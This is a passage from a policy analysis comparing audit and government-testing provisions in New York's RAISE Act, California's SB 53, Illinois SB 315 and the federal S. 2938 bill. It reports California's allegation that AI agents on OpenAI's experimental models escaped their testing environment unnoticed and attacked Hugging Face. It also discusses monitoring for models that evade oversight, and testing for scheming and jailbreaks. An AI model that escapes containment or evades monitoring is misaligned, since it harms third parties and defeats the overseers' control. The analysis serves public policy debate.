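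The New York State Senate's next version, S.6953-A, kept the audit but changed who received the results and how the penalties worked. The redacted report would go to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. That agency and the Attorney General could both demand the full report, except for anything federal law required the developer to withhold.

The first print set the maximum penalty at 5% of the total computing cost of the developer's frontier models for a first violation, and 15% for later ones. The A print replaced these percentages with $10 million and $30 million. The maximums are the same under both versions for a developer that has spent $200 million on computing. For one that has spent $1 billion, the change cut the maximum first penalty from $50 million to $10 million.

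The fixed amounts solved a practical problem with the first print, which based the penalty on a cost figure that the developer submitted with its audit report. A developer that refused an audit might never have submitted the figure needed to calculate its fine.

Both versions were much tougher than SB 1047 on developers that refused an audit. They did not limit fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, so a developer could have faced the full penalty, plus an injunction, just for turning its auditor away. Of the audit clauses in California and New York up to 2025, only the short-lived version of SB 1047 that would have barred unaudited models from the market had stronger enforcement.

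It is less clear when the RAISE Act lost its audit requirement, but the sponsors probably removed it in the B print, the later version that both houses passed in June 2025, before the bill reached Hochul. In its July analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called audits arguably the most significant difference between the two bills, but it linked to the earlier A print. In September, when SB 53 no longer had an audit either, the committee did not list audits among the differences. If the B print did drop the requirement, the committee was citing New York's example in favor of audits a month after New York's legislature had passed a bill without them.

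### Hochul's conditions and the 2026 amendment

New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the Legislature later passes a "chapter amendment" containing changes they have negotiated. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on these terms on December 19, 2025, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendment, S.8828, on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

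The amendment brought New York's law close to California's. The text published by the New York State Senate requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. New York's reports must therefore also state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, but developers have no duty to involve any.

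The RAISE Act's maximum fines fell to a tenth of those in the A print. They are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

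New York went further than California by creating a dedicated supervisor. The amendment sets up an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Large developers must register with the office, which also receives incident reports and can accept federal rules as an alternative standard for them. According to Davis Polk, the office shares enforcement with the Attorney General. The law firm Wiley explained in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the office can also make rules.

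The office could, for instance, use its rulemaking power to specify what a developer must say about its evaluators, which would restore some of the detail that California's September amendments removed. It probably could not require an audit, because an agency's rules must stay within the statute and the Legislature left audits out.

### A duty to disclose and a duty to admit

A company can comply with either law regardless of how much outside evaluation it uses, as long as it accurately reports how far outsiders were involved and does any outside evaluation it promised in its framework. For example, one company could give an outside laboratory six weeks with a version of its frontier model without safeguards and full access to its test records, another could pay a consultant to spend two days with the finished product, and a third could use no outside evaluators.

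Disclosure can still influence what companies do. A business customer or an insurer might avoid a company that used no outside evaluators, and a journalist might ask why it used none. But readers need to be able to tell a six-week examination from a two-day one, and a short statement about the "extent" of evaluators' involvement may not let them. They also have to trust that the company's statement is true. Both states can punish false statements, but officials first need some reason to suspect one.

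An audit duty requires the company to accept outside review. Someone with a legal right to the company's records compares them with its public claims, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The company would still have chosen and paid the auditor under every version of both bills, so the audit would not have been fully independent. But an auditor who must sign a report, and who can be fined for lying in it, is better able to resist pressure than a consultant under a private contract.

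Like SB 1047, even the strongest of these clauses did not clearly give anyone the right to test a model. A company could have run a poor test of its model's chemical weapons capabilities, recorded the results honestly, and shown its auditor complete and accurate records.

### Arguments for and against dropping the audits

The main argument for dropping the audit requirement is that the field is immature, an objection Lofgren had already raised to SB 1047. If a poorly qualified firm certifies a company's compliance, the public may trust the company more than it should. This is a serious objection to the early versions of New York's bill, under which audits would have begun within months. It is a weaker objection to California's clause, which called only for a compliance audit and allowed more than four years to prepare.

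Cost is another objection to audits, but for the companies still covered by California's final law, a yearly compliance audit would probably have cost little compared with training a frontier model. Fees and staff time would burden a barely covered company more than Google, but the amendments that removed the audit also raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, which exempted the companies with the strongest claim to hardship.

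The strongest argument for dropping the audits is probably political. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, and a law without audits does more than a vetoed bill with them. The sponsors did get signatures in both states. Still, it is hard to know whether Newsom would have vetoed SB 53 over an audit requirement. He did not mention audits in his 2024 veto message, and the working group he convened had called outside assessment essential. The California committee attributed the requirement's removal to opponents' concerns and did not mention a veto threat. Hochul had more obvious leverage, since she made her signature conditional on amendments, but the audit requirement was probably already gone from New York's bill by then.

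Critics, however, can point out that both laws leave developers to judge themselves. The company writes the framework, runs the tests, decides whether it has complied and drafts the public report. Its staff may be honest and still share its assumptions about what is dangerous, and they know that a bad result could delay a product. The working group's argument applies here, because more disclosure does not help with risks that the company has failed to notice.

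Dropping the audits may also have kept the auditing field immature, which was what opponents had complained about. Few firms will train auditors for a service that no law requires, and standards tend to develop through use. The California committee's plan to announce the duty years in advance reasonably addressed this problem. Opponents of the audits could have asked for a later date or a pilot scheme instead of removal. Illinois restored the audit in 2026, which suggests that the idea was still politically possible.

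### Enforcement in 2026

New York has spent 2026 preparing to enforce the RAISE Act, which is not yet in force. Its new AI oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". In November the office opened registration, which large developers must complete by January 1, 2027. On November 17 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026) describes the unit's purpose more broadly, as protecting New Yorkers' safety and privacy from AI harms.

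In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November over a July incident in which agents running on the company's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The cover of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant to the case, because the unfair competition law allows the state to sue over business practices that violate other statutes.

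The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, the company ignored or missed signs over several weeks that agents had escaped the testing environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. If that is right, OpenAI's public account of its monitoring was wrong, and no outsider had a legal right to check it beforehand. Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

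An auditor with access to OpenAI's monitoring records might have found the weakness before July, though a yearly audit could easily have missed a problem that developed over a few weeks. California's abandoned clause would have made no difference, because its first audits were not due until 2030.

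## Illinois SB 315: the first enacted audit requirement

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. It closely follows the California and New York laws but adds the yearly outside audit that both states left out. From 2028, the largest developers must hire an independent auditor to check whether they have followed the Act and their own frontier AI frameworks, and must publish the auditor's report with redactions. The auditor does not have to test any model, and the Act gives state officials no clear right to read the full report.

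### Covered developers and starting dates

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds as California. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, and a large frontier developer is one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Only large frontier developers need an auditor.

Summaries of the Act give different effective dates. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) gave January 1, 2028, for the whole law. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) described two stages, with most provisions starting in 2027. The statute supports the law firm's account, because it takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a later date for only two of the main duties.

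- **From January 1, 2027:** Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and pay a fee. They must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and regularly send the agency summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.
- **From January 1, 2028:** They must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and retain an auditor every year.

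The transparency reports due starting in 2027 must summarize risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois will not require until 2028. This should cause little trouble, because California already requires companies of this size to have a framework.

A company that enters the category later has 90 days before the audit duty begins. For example, a frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2028 would qualify on January 1, 2029, and would need an auditor from about April 1.

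### Competence, independence and pay

As under SB 1047, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. But Illinois sets several conditions that SB 1047 left to future state rules.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in outside specialists. No agency licenses auditors or approves a developer's choice of auditor, so the state would probably examine an auditor's competence only after the audit, if at all.

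The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements. An auditor can use those rules to plan the work and gather evidence, but not to judge whether a company properly tested a model for chemical weapons risks. The Act does not require anyone to write standards for AI audits, whereas SB 1047 would have required a state agency to issue binding ones.

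The Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. This rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer. It is less clear whether it rules out a firm that also sells the developer consulting services, because the Act does not define "financial interest" and allows the developer to pay the auditor for its work. For individual members of the audit team, the Act only requires the report to disclose any conflicts of interest.

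A developer may not make the auditor's payment, or its amount, depend on the audit's results. But it can hire a different firm the following year, so an auditor that wants repeat business still has an incentive to please the developer.

### Access to materials and the developer's security rules

The developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. If a company redacts its chemical weapons threshold from the public framework, the auditor can read the original. Test records and internal reports should also count, since an auditor could hardly check compliance without them. But the Act does not mention staff interviews, use of the model, versions with safeguards removed, or model weights, and the word "materials" does not naturally describe most of these.

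In return, the developer may impose security rules on the auditor. The Act's examples are:

- limits on taking notes;
- limits on copying, keeping or removing materials;
- review on the developer's premises;
- confidentiality requirements.

The list is not exhaustive. The rules must protect trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, but the Act does not expressly require them to be proportionate.

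Such rules make sense for a document that explains how to get weapons instructions out of a model. But if a developer applied them to every record, the auditor would struggle to do the job well. Auditors normally keep working papers so that someone else can check how they reached their conclusions. An auditor who could not take notes or keep copies might have little evidence to support a favorable report if the Attorney General later questioned it.

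Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to settle these rules early and write them into their contracts with auditors. Developers will have the stronger position in those negotiations because they can hire a different auditor.

Confidentiality terms could also discourage an auditor from reporting a serious violation to the state. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois protects whistleblowers more strongly than California does, partly by requiring monthly updates to employees who report problems through a company's anonymous internal process. But the Act's whistleblower protections cover a developer's employees and, unlike SB 1047's, not its contractors.

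### A compliance audit without model testing

The audit covers the section of the Act that sets rules for the framework, the transparency reports and the summaries of internal risks, and that bans false statements. It does not cover the sections on incident reporting and whistleblowers, although the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

An auditor could meet every requirement of the Act without using an AI system, although the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* described the law as enabling "independent inspections of AI systems". The auditor must check that the developer ran the tests its framework promises and acted on the scores, but does not have to repeat the tests or judge the thresholds. The Act does not forbid testing if the developer agrees to it, but a developer would probably meet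 its duty by providing only records.

Scott Wisor is the policy director of Secure AI, a nonprofit that helped shape the bill. He told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework, and have an evaluator confirm it, while its model was "still a risky thing to have out in the world". He called the law a huge step forward and said the next step would be more outside evaluation of the risks, including judgments about when models are ready for release. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, likewise describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards.

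The ban on false statements extends the audit slightly beyond the developer's framework. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about their models' catastrophic risks or how they manage those risks. If a company announced that its model could not help anyone make a chemical weapon, but its own test records showed that it could, the auditor would have to report a violation regardless of what the company promised in its framework. However, the Act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and the auditor would still be relying on the company's own tests.

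Unlike California's abandoned 2025 clause, the Illinois law gives the auditor no specific duty to point out promises that are too vague to check.

The framework must also address risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. Auditors will therefore examine the kind of monitoring at issue in California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

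### The auditor's report and its readers

The report must include:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority;
- a list of the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, and the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts;
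- the audit's methods and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The description of methods could be valuable to readers because it should show whether the auditor interviewed staff or used the model, or only read documents.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. The Act does not set a deadline for the auditor to finish. The rules on what developers may redact and how they must explain redactions closely follow California's. Developers must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years.

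State officials may request access to the report, but the developer can make the same kinds of redactions for them as for the public. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General demand the full text. The Illinois Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected some to reach the state, perhaps through voluntary disclosure or a lawsuit. Still, officials cannot easily tell whether a redacted passage hides a trade secret or evidence of a violation. This is probably the most serious weakness in the clause, because the state depends on these reports to learn about violations it might penalize.

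### Penalties and enforcement

The enrolled text sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. They apply to a developer that fails to have an audit performed, publish a required document, or report an incident, and to one that breaks its own framework or makes a prohibited false statement. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

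The fines are small, but a developer can be fined just for refusing an audit. The state does not have to prove harm or an imminent threat, as California would have had to under SB 1047's main penalty.

The penalty section does not list denial of access as a violation, so a developer that hired an auditor and then withheld important records would be harder to penalize. The Attorney General could argue that an audit without the necessary materials is not the audit the Act requires. That seems the better reading, but a court would have to accept it. The section provides only for fines and does not expressly authorize courts to order a developer to cooperate. The Act does not bar a developer from selling an unaudited model.

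Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and the Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. The emergency agency can separately fine a developer $1,000 a day for operating in Illinois without a current disclosure statement or for filing a false one. But a developer doesn't need an audit to file the statement.

The Act's penalty section does not apply to auditors. An auditor who signed a false report might face a claim for fraud or breach of contract, but no punishment under the Act itself. SB 1047 and California's 2025 clause would both have fined auditors who broke the rules.

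### How the Senate amendments changed the audit

As introduced in January 2025, SB 315 would have made only technical changes to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. On May 11, 2026, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed an amendment that replaced the entire text with AI provisions. Using a bill already partway through the Senate saved time late in the session.

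The first version of the audit clause, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), resembled the one in SB 1047. It required auditors to follow "best practices" and gave them access to unredacted materials "as necessary", but set no qualifications for them. At a committee hearing on May 13, the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, complained that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbor from serving as an auditor.

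On May 19, Edly-Allen filed a second amendment, which contained the audit clause in the form that became law.

| Term | First amendment, May 11 | Second amendment and final law |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Auditor's qualifications | None stated | Demonstrated competence, including experience engaging frontier safety experts |
| Independence | "Independent" audit, without further rules | No financial interest on either side; no payment tied to results |
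| Developer's security rules | None stated | Limits on notes and copying, on-site review, confidentiality |
| Findings | Any noncompliance the auditor identifies | Substantial compliance and material deviations |
| State's access on request | Report with only the redactions federal law requires | Report with redactions for trade secrets, security and other listed reasons |
| Publication deadline | None stated | 30 days after the developer receives the report |
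| Maximum penalties | $1 million, then $3 million | The same |

The changes made the auditor more credible but gave the state less information. They also let auditors leave out minor violations, which is reasonable for clerical errors but requires someone to judge which violations are minor.

*Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that the amendments reflected requests and recommendations from the emergency agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, but it does not match each change to the group that wanted it. The auditor qualifications clearly answer Curran's complaint. Anthropic may have asked for the security rules, which a developer would be expected to want, and the agency may have asked for the new fees, which would help pay for its work, but these are guesses. The amendments also delayed the framework requirement to 2028 and clarified that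 the Act creates no right to sue.

Two short amendments followed, which the Illinois General Assembly dates to May 20 and May 21. The first removed a limit on local rules about the use of AI in commercial communications. The second deleted two sentences that would have excluded a frontier model's original developer from responsibility for an unaffiliated company's modified version. Without them, the Act is less clear about who is responsible. Jeremy Kudon, who leads the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, warned that small companies building on large models could fall within the definition of a frontier developer. Even if they did, they would not need an auditor unless their revenue passed $500 million.

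The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). All five opponents were Republicans, but Curran, also a Republican, became a co-sponsor. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) later summarized the law favorably and mentioned its standards for auditors' expertise and independence.

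### Why the audit requirement survived

The technology industry was divided. TechNet, a trade group that had also opposed California's SB 53, objected that auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Kudon called the audits an expensive requirement for startups with few or no lawyers. But OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies most likely to need audits, supported the bill.

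OpenAI supported SB 315 mainly because it wanted consistency between states. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee in April that the federal government was well placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could create a "de facto national direction of travel" by passing aligned laws. The company later called SB 315 "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

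According to the local television station WAND, Anthropic argued that the bill would make the voluntary safety practices of leading labs a baseline for every developer. A company that already pays for outside reviews has a commercial reason to want its competitors to do the same. The Illinois clause also avoided the "reasonable care" standard that had worried Anthropic in SB 1047.

The sponsors could also point out that they were adding only one major duty to requirements the companies already had to meet elsewhere. Illinois Senate Democrats had included SB 315 in a package of eight AI bills, modeled partly on laws in California and New York. State Senator Bill Cunningham said the aim was a "de facto national standard", according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate AI*. Legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market.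 Kudon objected that the audits broke with the plan for all three states to follow the same framework in the first year. His objection had merit, but a company can meet all three laws by following the strictest.

Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, said that before keeping the audit clause, legislators had looked into whether anyone could do the audits. He cited small specialist firms and large international accounting firms (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Latham & Watkins was less optimistic about the short term, noting that traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

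Kudon's cost argument was weak for the companies that need an audit. A company with $500 million in revenue can presumably afford a yearly review of its records, though Kudon called that revenue "actually not that much money" as AI grows.

The bill was also modest, which probably helped it pass. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that it reflected what legislators thought was politically achievable. Iwry welcomed it but asked whether such laws would lead to stronger rules or become the long-term norm.

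### Earlier and competing bills

Earlier bills, including Illinois HB 3506, Illinois HB 4705, and Michigan HB 4668, also proposed outside audits, but none had become law when Pritzker signed SB 315.

Edly-Allen had also tried other bills. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), filed in February, combined audits of large frontier developers with child protection plans, which would also have applied to large chatbot providers, including companies with no connection to frontier models. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) had the same title as the eventual law and a similar framework requirement. It went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, the day after the Senate passed SB 315.

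Cunningham had introduced a very different bill in February. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have protected frontier developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Developers could also have qualified by agreeing to follow European Union safety requirements or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Cunningham later co-sponsored SB 315, which offers no such protection.

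### Preparations for the first audits

The emergency agency needs to have its disclosure form, fees and incident reporting system ready for January 2027. It has less to do before the audits begin, because the Act does not require it to license auditors or write audit standards. Its first annual report, due by January 1, 2029, must include any changes the agency recommends to the Act.

Latham & Watkins advises developers to start looking for auditors now and to consider firms with experience in related work, such as cybersecurity audits. It also suggests putting a senior official in charge of AI safety, giving the board or one of its committees oversight of catastrophic risk, and documenting how staff should escalate serious incidents. The auditor must assess these arrangements, so the law may change how companies organize their safety work before the first audit.

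Developers may eventually be able to comply with federal rules instead of the Act. The emergency agency can designate such rules only if they are substantially equivalent to the Act and require independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois. Trump's June executive order would not qualify, since it requires no audits. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress with a similar audit clause, might come closer to qualifying. Congress could also override the Illinois law before the first audit takes place.

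## The Hawley–Blumenthal bill: compulsory testing by the Department of Energy

S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the federal government, rather than auditors whom developers choose, examine frontier models. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it on September 29, 2025. Developers would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over their model weights on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. They would not have to pass the tests. The Senate has not voted on the bill.

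### Earlier federal testing bills

Most earlier federal proposals would have improved the government's ability to test AI without obliging companies to cooperate.

The TEST AI Act, by Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, directed NIST and the Department of Energy to build joint test facilities, including classified ones where necessary, but placed no duty on developers. His office's summary of the bill, *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act*, argues that only the Department of Energy has the computing and data resources to build and test advanced AI systems.

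Senator Joe Manchin's *Department of Energy AI Act*, introduced in 2024, was far more expensive. It would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, mostly to develop AI for science and security. Part of the money would have paid for a program to evaluate risks, such as a model's ability to help design nuclear weapons or deceive its operators. Companies could have joined as partners, but the program would have had no power to force them to provide their models.

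Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito proposed the VET AI Act, under which NIST would have written voluntary guidelines for private assessors. *Auditors would verify risk management claims of AI companies*, from Hickenlooper's office, presented this as a way to check what companies say about their own safety, but the bill would not have required any company to hire an auditor.

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act in December 2024. It was the only one of these bills that would have imposed requirements on frontier developers. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review their safeguards before they released a model. The bill lapsed about two weeks after it was introduced, when that Congress ended.

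None of the four earlier bills had become law when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938. Like the TEST AI Act, it would use the Department of Energy's laboratories, but it would make participation compulsory.

### Covered systems and developers

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The definition has no revenue or cost test, so a startup with such a system would have the same duties as Google. The duties also apply to anyone who owns or "substantially modifies" such a system for use in commerce. A small company that retrained a large published model might therefore have these duties too, but the bill does not explain how much modification is substantial.

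The Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. In practice, every update would need something close to a second law. SB 1047 would have let a California agency revise that bill's computing threshold every year. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that better training methods can make models much more capable without a matching increase in computing. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would miss a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below the threshold, and the Secretary could not change the definition to cover it without Congress.

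### What developers must hand over

On request, a developer must give the Secretary whatever materials and information are "necessary to carry out the program". These may include:

- the system's underlying code;
- the data used to train it;
- the model weights;
- the "interface engine", or other software that implements the system;
- detailed information about its training, design or other aspects.

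No state bill provided for nearly this much access. With the weights, government scientists could run their own tests without the developer observing them, and the code and interface software would let them examine filters outside the weights. The list is not exhaustive, so the Secretary could probably ask for internal test results too. The bill does not mention interviews with staff.

The main limit on requests is the word "necessary". A company might accept that testers need the weights but dispute that they need all of its training data. The bill provides no appeal, and a company that went to court and lost could owe another $1 million for every day it had refused the request.

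Developers must take part whether or not they plan to release the model. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) is a favorable analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the premature development of superintelligence. It nonetheless criticizes the bill for requiring no disclosure before training or internal use. The bill partly addresses this by letting the Secretary ask about a model kept in-house once its training passes 10^26 operations. But the Secretary would have to know that the model exists, and no clause requires the developer to report it.

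### The testing program

The Department of Energy would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program. It would offer standardized and classified tests, including attempts to "jailbreak" a model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. The testers would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers. Where feasible, the department would also arrange independent third-party assessments and "blind" evaluations, a term the bill does not define.

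The tests would estimate the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident". This category is much broader than catastrophic risk in the state laws, because it has no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. It covers:

- loss of control over a system;
- the risk that an enemy turns a system into a weapon;
- threats to critical infrastructure;
- "scheming", meaning that a system deceives the people who design or operate it;
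- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets;
- attempts to carry out any of these.

Some of the bill's definitions would be hard to apply. Loss of control includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which, read literally, would cover a chatbot that writes 300 words when the user asked for 200. Effects on labor markets would also be hard to assess. Scientists can measure whether a model gives accurate weapons instructions, but no test before its release can show how many people will lose their jobs to it. The department would have to narrow its task considerably to produce useful results.

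The bill has the government test AI models rather than audit their developers. It does not require a frontier AI framework or any check of a developer's own practices, such as its monitoring.

### A ban on release without a pass mark

Nobody may deploy an advanced system commercially without taking part in the testing program and providing the required materials. Deploying means giving anyone outside the developer access, whether by selling the system or by publishing its weights, so internal use does not count.

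The bill contains no safety criteria and gives no official the job of approving or rejecting a model. If testers found that a model gave working instructions for a chemical weapon, the department would send the developer a formal report on the risks. A developer that had cooperated fully could still release the model under this bill. Several news reports nevertheless treated the bill as a system of government approval. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a model would have to meet the bill's "required safety criteria" before going to market. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, referred to testing and approval before deployment.

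The bill is less clear about whether a developer has to wait for that report. It sets no deadline for the tests and does not specify what "participate" involves. The department could argue that a company that releases its model before testing ends has stopped participating. Most companies would probably wait rather than risk a fine of $1 million a day, so the department might be able to delay releases even though it has no power to forbid them.

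The bill also does not say how the ban applies to models already on sale. It does not delay the start of the ban, so for up to 90 days developers might have to take part in a program that does not yet exist.

### The penalty

A developer that refuses to take part, withholds materials or deploys without complying "shall be fined not less than $1,000,000 per day". The fine for refusing applies even if the developer has caused no harm and released nothing. A developer that refused for a year would owe at least $365 million. The Illinois law caps the penalty for a developer's first failure to have an audit at $1 million in total.

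Biometric Update judged the fine high enough to hurt even the largest AI companies, though this depends partly on how much a court imposes. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue might accept the minimum fine to keep its weights private, since a full year of it would be less than 4% of revenue. But the bill sets no maximum, so a judge could impose much more. The minimum could ruin a startup, and a judge could not reduce it for a minor or accidental violation. The bill also does not specify who would bring the case, and it gives developers no time to correct a mistake.

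### Reports to Congress and the expiry date

Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan, based on the test results, for permanent federal oversight, and update it at least once a year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously, and suggest whether Congress should create a new agency or provide more money.

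The program must also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". Reason called this ominous, while MIRI saw it as evidence that the sponsors take superintelligence seriously. The clause only requires the program to develop options, so the government could not take over a company under this bill.

Blumenthal said the bill would give the public the information it needs to benefit from AI and avoid its pitfalls, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. S. 2938 does not guarantee this, because it requires reports to developers and to Congress but does not require the department to publish any results. Much of the testing would also be classified. Illinois residents, by contrast, will be able to read at least a redacted audit report.

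The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so the bill is something like a long experiment that would mainly produce evidence for a later law.

### Confidentiality, weight security and contractors

S. 2938 would require AI companies to give the Department of Energy their most valuable files, but it contains no rules for protecting them. It does not limit who in the government may see the materials, how long the department may keep them, or what it may use them for. It does not require the department to encrypt the weights, store them on isolated computers, or report a theft to the developer. It also does not require testers to work on the developer's own servers when that would be enough for the test.

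Existing law fills part of the gap. Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without authority, and agencies can generally withhold confidential business information from public records requests. Classification would also protect some of the test material. But the criminal law on disclosure is written mainly for federal employees, and private contractors operate nearly all of the department's national laboratories. The bill also provides for third-party assessments without requiring the assessors to be free of conflicts of interest or to keep what they learn secret. An assessor could also work for a competing developer. The department would have to address these problems in its contracts.

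The drafters had a precedent for stronger protections in the Department of Energy AI Act, which required "robust cybersecurity measures" and directed the department to protect information that companies shared with it. Those clauses were short and general, but they applied to voluntary partners. Companies required to hand over their weights have a stronger claim to protection.

### The case for government testers

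The senators' main argument is that voluntary testing depends on the goodwill of both sides. Hawley said in September 2026 that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "firm it up", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). CAISI's agreements let a developer withhold a model, which the bill would prohibit. This is a good argument for making testing compulsory, but not specifically for having the government do it, since a statute can also give private auditors a right of access, as Illinois has done.

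Classified knowledge is a better reason to have the government do the testing. A private auditor can report that a model answered a question about nuclear weapons design, but checking the answer requires knowing how the weapons work, and much of that knowledge is secret. The Department of Energy's laboratories design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. According to the findings in the Department of Energy AI Act, the department has 17 national laboratories with more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and classified computing systems.

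The advantage is smaller for loss of control and scheming, which are not traditional weapons problems. Much of the expertise in those areas is at AI companies and a few small private organizations. When Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents in September 2026, the witnesses included the heads of two of these organizations, METR and Apollo Research. The bill would let the department involve such groups, but only "to the extent feasible".

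Unlike auditors under the Illinois law, government scientists also don't rely on a developer to hire them again next year. They would still face other pressures. The Department of Energy builds its own AI models, and the 2024 bill would have had it seek partnerships with technology companies, so its officials might hesitate to embarrass a partner. They also answer to political appointees. CAISI's decision to stop publishing its safety reports shows that a government tester can withhold findings without any commercial motive, and S. 2938 doesn't protect testers who reach an unwelcome conclusion.

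### Objections to government testing

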